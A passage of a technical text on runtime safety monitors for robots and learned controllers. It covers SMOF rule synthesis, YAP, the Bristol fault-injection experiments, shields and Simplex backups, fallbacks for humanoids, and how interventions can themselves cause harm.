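The automatic search found three sets of rules for the arm. Two of them left two states in which the robot could not remain, and the third left only one, so the researchers chose it. With those rules, the robot can pass through "just below the limit, arm extended", but the brakes soon slow it down.

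For another hazard on the same robot, the search found no acceptable set of monitor rules. Boxes can slide off the base if the robot drives too fast, so it has a lower speed limit when it carries one. The monitor could only brake, and in the model a box could appear on the base at any moment. The monitor could therefore prevent a violation only by keeping the robot below the lower limit even when it was empty.

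The researchers then added an assumption that only the robot's own gripper puts boxes on the base. This time the search found 32 sets of rules, which they considered too many to choose from comfortably. They also point out that, under this assumption, the rules no longer cover a worker who ignores the regulations and puts a box on the robot by hand. The model checker will never identify that case, but a HAZOP team would probably think of it within minutes.

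#### What a monitor can't take on

These first results came from models, and the researchers had not yet built the monitor into a complete robot. A later paper from the group, *SMOF*, reports a successful application to a mobile manipulator that works alongside people. LAAS-CNRS's *Safety monitors for critical autonomous systems* lists three robots from industrial partners: a manufacturing robot from Kuka, an airport maintenance robot from Sterela and a livestock-feeding robot from Kuhn.

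Sterela's robot measures the brightness of runway lights at night, with an operator at the end of the runway who can't see it directly. The HAZOP-UML study considered 1,623 deviations and identified ten highly critical hazards, of which the monitor could address only four:

- dangerous speed
- movement into a forbidden zone
- collision with an obstacle
- failure to clear the runway for an emergency landing

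Most of the other six depend on operating rules. For example, the control tower has to confirm that no plane will use the runway.

The emergency landing made the engineers change their plan. They had first intended the robot to drive itself off the runway, but relying on this would have required them to guarantee its navigation, battery, sensors and motors. They decided instead that the monitor would ensure the robot's position was always known, so that the operator could fetch the robot. This was much easier to guarantee, and nobody would have looked for it if the team had planned to add the monitor at the end.

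### Choosing among responses with YAP

SMOF aims to exclude hazards entirely. *YAP* (Gleirscher, 2020) allows for sensors that fail and people who break rules, and compares several responses to the same hazard. Its example is a work cell in which a robot arm takes a metal part from a shared workbench to a welder and brings it back.

For each hazard, the engineer describes how the cell detects it, how the monitor could respond and when normal work may resume. If someone enters the safeguarded area while the robot is working, for example, the monitor could do one of three things:

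| Response | Effect |
|---|---|
| Speed and separation monitoring | The robot keeps working, within limits that depend on how close the person is |
| Monitored stop | The robot stands still and can resume when the person has left |
| Emergency stop | The cell shuts down its movement for protection |

The engineer also estimates how much each response disrupts production and annoys the worker. YAP converts all of this into a model for PRISM, a probabilistic model checker, which searches for the best response in each situation. An engineer could ask for the most productive monitor that keeps accumulated risk below a given level, then check it against further safety properties.

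The return to normal work gets as much attention as the stop. When a worker reaches onto the shared bench, a light barrier detects it, the robot stops, and the system signals the worker to leave. Once the worker has left, the robot may return to normal mode only if no other hazard is active. Without this condition, the monitor could restart the arm when the bench was clear, even though a second person was standing by the welder.

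To allow for failure, someone has to supply the probabilities. In the example, the range detector misses 5 per cent of the people who enter, and a worker who isn't allowed in goes in anyway 20 per cent of the time. Together, these give up to a 1 per cent chance of an unnoticed forbidden entry at each opportunity. Gleirscher chose such numbers to illustrate the method and reports no trial on a real cell.

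### Injected faults in Bristol

In *Building Safer Robots*, Woodman, Winfield and colleagues (2012) tested whether a monitor would stop a misbehaving controller. Their simulated robot picks up parts, checks their quality and puts each on one of two conveyors. In one version of the task, it also takes parts from a person's hand.

The researchers analysed the task with SHARD's guide words and a checklist of things in the robot's surroundings, and derived 22 safety rules. Seven came from the checklist, including rules about a wet floor and about someone pushing the robot. Three rules abort the task, 14 stop some or all of the robot's movements and five only slow the robot down. Each rule applies to particular movements, so the monitor can prevent the robot from driving forward but still let it back away.

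They then injected faults. In one experiment, 72 seconds into the task, the controller received a false command to drive forward while the robot was standing at a table. The rule about the table was active, so the monitor refused the command and the robot stayed where it was. The researchers say this was to be expected. The experiment confirms that the override works, but it tested only one fault, for which a suitable rule already existed, so it is little evidence of how often the 22 rules would be enough.

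The sensor experiments are more informative. The monitor takes several readings and calculates a confidence value from how much they vary. Two wrong distance readings injected in quick succession lowered the confidence below the required 0.7, and the monitor stopped the robot. It also detected a complete sensor failure.

However, the confidence value is twice the required level minus σ/n, where σ is the standard deviation of the readings and *n* is their number. If all the readings are the same, σ is 0 and the confidence is at its maximum. The cart's sensor repeated an old "clear" reading while the cart drove into a bed, and those readings would have had maximum confidence.

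Even short rules need checking. According to the description of this experiment, the monitor should stop the robot if the distance is under 200 mm or the confidence is under 0.7. The printed rule stops it only if the distance is under 200 mm and the confidence is at least 0.7, which would let the robot keep driving with a failed sensor. The program evidently behaved as described, so the error may be only in the paper, but a model checker would find the same error in a real monitor at once.

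#### The monitor's own delay

The monitor took an average of 218 ms to restrict the motors after a person appeared in front of the robot. In that time, the robot moves 3.3 cm at its top speed of 0.15 m/s, and the cart would move 22 cm at 1.0 m/s.

A warning margin has to cover the longest delay, not the average. Woodman and colleagues report only that their system reacts in under 0.5 s. If the cart took 0.5 s to react, it would travel 0.5 m before braking and another 0.5 m while braking, so its margin would be 1.0 m instead of 0.7 m, before any allowance for sensor error.

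One of the Bristol rules, based on the standard ISO 13855, uses a simpler calculation. The distance to a person must be greater than the robot's speed multiplied by its stopping time, plus a fixed minimum. The cart takes 1.2 s to stop, including 0.2 s to react, so the rule requires 1.2 m plus the minimum. This is more cautious than 0.7 m because the calculation uses the cart's full speed for the whole stopping time.

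### Backups and shields for learned controllers

Engineers apply the pattern to learned controllers in two main ways. In the first, often called the Simplex architecture, the monitor switches the whole robot to a simpler, verified backup controller. In the second, a *shield* instead checks each of the learned controller's actions and replaces only those that would break the rule.

#### Switching to a backup

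The cart's backup could be a few lines of code that apply the brakes. Engineers would have to prove that braking still stops the cart in time from every state in which the monitor might switch, which the condition d > v²/2b + εv ensures. They would also have to decide when to return control to the network. If the monitor did so as soon as the gap rose above 0.75 m, the network could immediately drive forward again, and the cart would jerk back and forth at the edge of the margin. To prevent this, the fallback behaviour in the table waits for a gap of 1 m.

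#### Filtering single actions

A shield for the cart would let the network choose any speed up to the highest from which the cart could still stop. With brakes of 1 m/s² and a reaction time of 0.2 s, the braking condition becomes v²/2 + 0.2v < d. Solving it for the speed gives:

v < √(0.04 + 2d) − 0.2

| Gap ahead, less the sensor error | Highest permitted speed |
|---|---|
| 0.1 m | 0.29 m/s |
| 0.3 m | 0.60 m/s |
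| 0.5 m | 0.82 m/s |
| 0.7 m or more | 1.0 m/s |

If the network commands 0.5 m/s with 0.3 m to go, the shield does nothing. If the network commands 0.9 m/s, the shield sends 0.6 m/s instead, and if the cart is already moving faster than the limit, the shield brakes. The network controls the steering throughout, so the cart stays more useful than it would if the backup took over.

Nearly all of the Turtlebot networks that Amir and colleagues checked violated at least one collision property. A shield could enforce these properties on all the networks, without retraining or inspecting them, by replacing "forward" with a turn whenever the way is blocked and another direction is free. But such a shield would not stop a robot from turning on the spot forever. It might make this more likely, because if a network kept outputting "forward", the shield would keep replacing it with a turn.

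#### What changes for large models

For a robot controlled by a model such as π0.7, a monitor would sit between the model and the motors. It could check each movement against limits on speed, force and position before the arm carries it out. A proof that the monitor enforces these limits wouldn't need to include the prompt, the camera images or the model's billions of weights.

This design removes several of the difficulties that large learned controllers pose for HAZOP and model checking, at least for the rules that the monitor enforces. Analysts don't need a design intent for the inner parts of the network or a small model of its behaviour. Retraining the network doesn't invalidate the proof either, as long as the robot's body, brakes and sensors stay the same. A company that updates its network every few months could keep the same monitor for years.

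A monitor can also greatly reduce the 30 million failure-free hours that engineers need to demonstrate a rate of 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour. Suppose they show two things separately:

| Claim | Test needed for 95 per cent confidence |
|---|---|
| The learned controller needs the monitor's help at most once in 10,000 hours | 30,000 hours in which it never needs help |
| The monitor fails at most once in 1,000 times that it is needed | 3,000 staged emergencies without a failure |

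If the two kinds of failure are independent, the combined rate is 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁷ per hour. A hundred robots could complete the 30,000 hours in under two weeks. The other test would take 50 hours to run 3,000 emergencies at one a minute.

The multiplication is valid only if the conditions that make the controller fail don't also make the monitor fail. A camera and a laser scanner could easily both miss a glass door, and then the monitor would fail at the same time as the controller. The calculation also covers only the hazards for which the monitor has a rule.

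Any test of such a robot has to measure task success, because a monitor can reach a violation rate of zero by blocking every movement. A useful test runs the same robot on the same tasks with and without the monitor, and counts both violations and completed tasks.

### When the monitor has to recognise what it sees

The cart's monitor can use a laser scanner because it doesn't matter whether the obstacle ahead is a bed or a nurse. A robot that may push through a curtain but not into a person has to identify the objects around it, and so does a car that has to predict where other road users are going. Bloomfield and Rushby consider it difficult to build monitors for such systems without using machine learning in the monitors too. A monitor that uses machine learning has the same weakness as the controller it guards. *Towards safety monitoring of ML-based perception tasks of autonomous systems*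 warns that a learned model can make a wrong decision even when it reports 99 per cent confidence, so the monitor can't simply rely on the network's confidence estimate.

*Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) surveys research on this problem, which has become a field of its own. Bloomfield and Rushby propose arranging guards in layers. A guard that uses learned perception would itself be guarded by a simpler or differently built one, and the innermost layers would be conventional components that engineers can fully verify. For the car, the last layer might be a radar that triggers the brakes for anything solid.

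They also recommend *diversity*, which means using systems unlikely to make the same mistake. Its value depends on how different the systems are. If two detectors each miss one person in 1,000 and their mistakes are independent, both miss the same person once in a million. If darkness or an unusual posture causes a tenth of the first detector's misses and always makes the second one miss too, both miss at least one person in 10,000, which is a hundred times as many. Two networks trained on the same pictures probably share far more than a tenth of their mistakes.

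Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that engineers of such systems need to both guard the learned parts and improve them. The learned controller can therefore stay entirely unproved only where simple sensors can detect the hazard.

### Hazards of meaning

SMOF's rules compare measured quantities with fixed limits, such as a speed with a maximum. A household robot that moves slowly, grips gently and keeps the required distance might break none of these rules while handing a toddler a bottle of bleach.

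Engineers can sometimes replace the missing rule with a physical barrier or a list. The manufacturer could require bleach to stay in a locked cupboard that the robot can't open, or let the robot carry only objects on an approved list when a child is at home. These rules are exact enough to check, but someone has to write the list, and the robot has to recognise the objects and the child.

A second model could also judge each plan before the robot acts. Bloomfield and Rushby consider rules based on general principles and ethics, alongside physical limits, as ways to enforce acceptable behaviour. Such a model might well catch the bleach. But it would lack the properties that made the cart's monitor trustworthy, because it would be another learned component with no proof and might share the first model's misunderstandings.

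This problem extends beyond language and learning. The airport robot's monitor could address four hazards out of ten, even though the robot had only five use cases and worked on a closed runway. The share would probably be much lower for a robot that does whatever a family asks.

### Robots with no safe stop

Most of the monitors described so far stop the robot as their fallback, which isn't always safe. MIRAS can't safely stop when a patient is halfway out of a chair. Robot accidents often involve a machine crushing someone against an object, and an arm that freezes in that position keeps the person trapped.

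Walking robots always have this problem, because they have to keep moving to stay upright. If the monitor cuts power to a 60 kg, 1.7 m tall humanoid, the robot falls over. If it falls like a rigid pole, it releases about 500 J, more than three times the energy of the 300 kg factory tug at 1 m/s, and its head hits the floor at about 7 m/s. ISO has begun work on a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay upright.

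A better fallback for a humanoid would be to take another step, crouch and sit down. This requires working motors, a working balance controller and clear floor, so engineers have to verify more than a few lines of code that apply the brakes. If the balance controller is a neural network, the fallback may be as hard to verify as the controller it replaces.

Helicopters can't stop in mid-air and switch off either, so researchers computed a library of emergency trajectories in advance, and the safety system picks one during the flight. Engineers still have to guarantee that the helicopter can follow the chosen trajectory, but they don't have to certify the whole planner. A humanoid could have a similar library of ways to sit down, with a rule that it only enters states from which at least one of them works. It would have to plan for an emergency with every step, and it might have to avoid stairs.

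The alternative is to accept that the robot may fall and to keep people out of its reach. A 1.7 m robot needs at least 1.7 m of free space on every side, plus any distance it travels as it falls. That is feasible in a warehouse aisle, but not when the robot has to help someone out of bed.

### Interventions that cause harm

Each intervention is also a new robot behaviour with its own hazards. Gleirscher (2019), in *Risk Structures*, gives the example of a car's airbag, which can fail to inflate in a crash but can also inflate for no reason and cause a crash by startling the driver.

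Even a low rate of false alarms can stop the cart often. Its monitor makes ten decisions a second, or 36,000 an hour. If one in 1,000 is an unnecessary stop, the cart stops unnecessarily 36 times an hour. Somebody carrying a tray behind it may walk into it, and the staff will soon look for a way to switch the monitor off.

Designers sometimes provide that switch themselves. *Hazard Analysis of Collaborative Automation Systems* (Huck, Selvaraj and colleagues, 2022) studies a workstation where a laser scanner stops the robot if the worker comes close. The worker can override the scanner to inspect the robot's work from nearby. The researchers used a program to find every sequence of events that puts the worker in the shared space while the robot is running, and it found 22 sequences of up to ten events. In one of them, the worker starts the robot with the override on, fetches a part from the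 table and reaches in to put it down in front of the moving robot.

Their formal model leaves out how long the robot takes to stop, so some of the sequences might be harmless in practice. The researchers therefore replayed them in a detailed simulation to judge how dangerous each one was. They found significantly more hazards by combining the two methods than by using simulation alone.

Interventions can also conflict. A car might have one rule to brake when it gets too close to the car in front and another to speed up when the car behind gets too close, and both apply in a queue of traffic. SMOF's final step checks for such conflicts before anyone builds the monitor. Some don't show up in the model, so an expert also has to review a list of interventions that could occur together. The Bristol system also checks for conflicts while the robot is running, and stops the robot if two restrictions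 contradict each other. Stopping is reasonable for a slow wheeled robot but could be disastrous on a motorway.

The best remedy for most of these problems is to intervene earlier and more gently. The cart could slow down at 2 m, as its original controller did, and brake fully only in the last 0.75 m. Engineers can also record every intervention. Woodman and colleagues found from their logs that their robot was constantly correcting its direction, and they traced this to a threshold that was too strict. If the cart's monitor started to brake twice as often after an update to the network, the hospital would have a warning before anyone got hurt.

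Woodman and colleagues suggest also using the refused commands to train the controller. This could reduce the number of interventions. But if training doesn't penalize the network when the monitor brakes, the network may learn to drive at full speed up to the margin every time. The cart would then rely on the monitor for routine braking and have no backup if the monitor failed.
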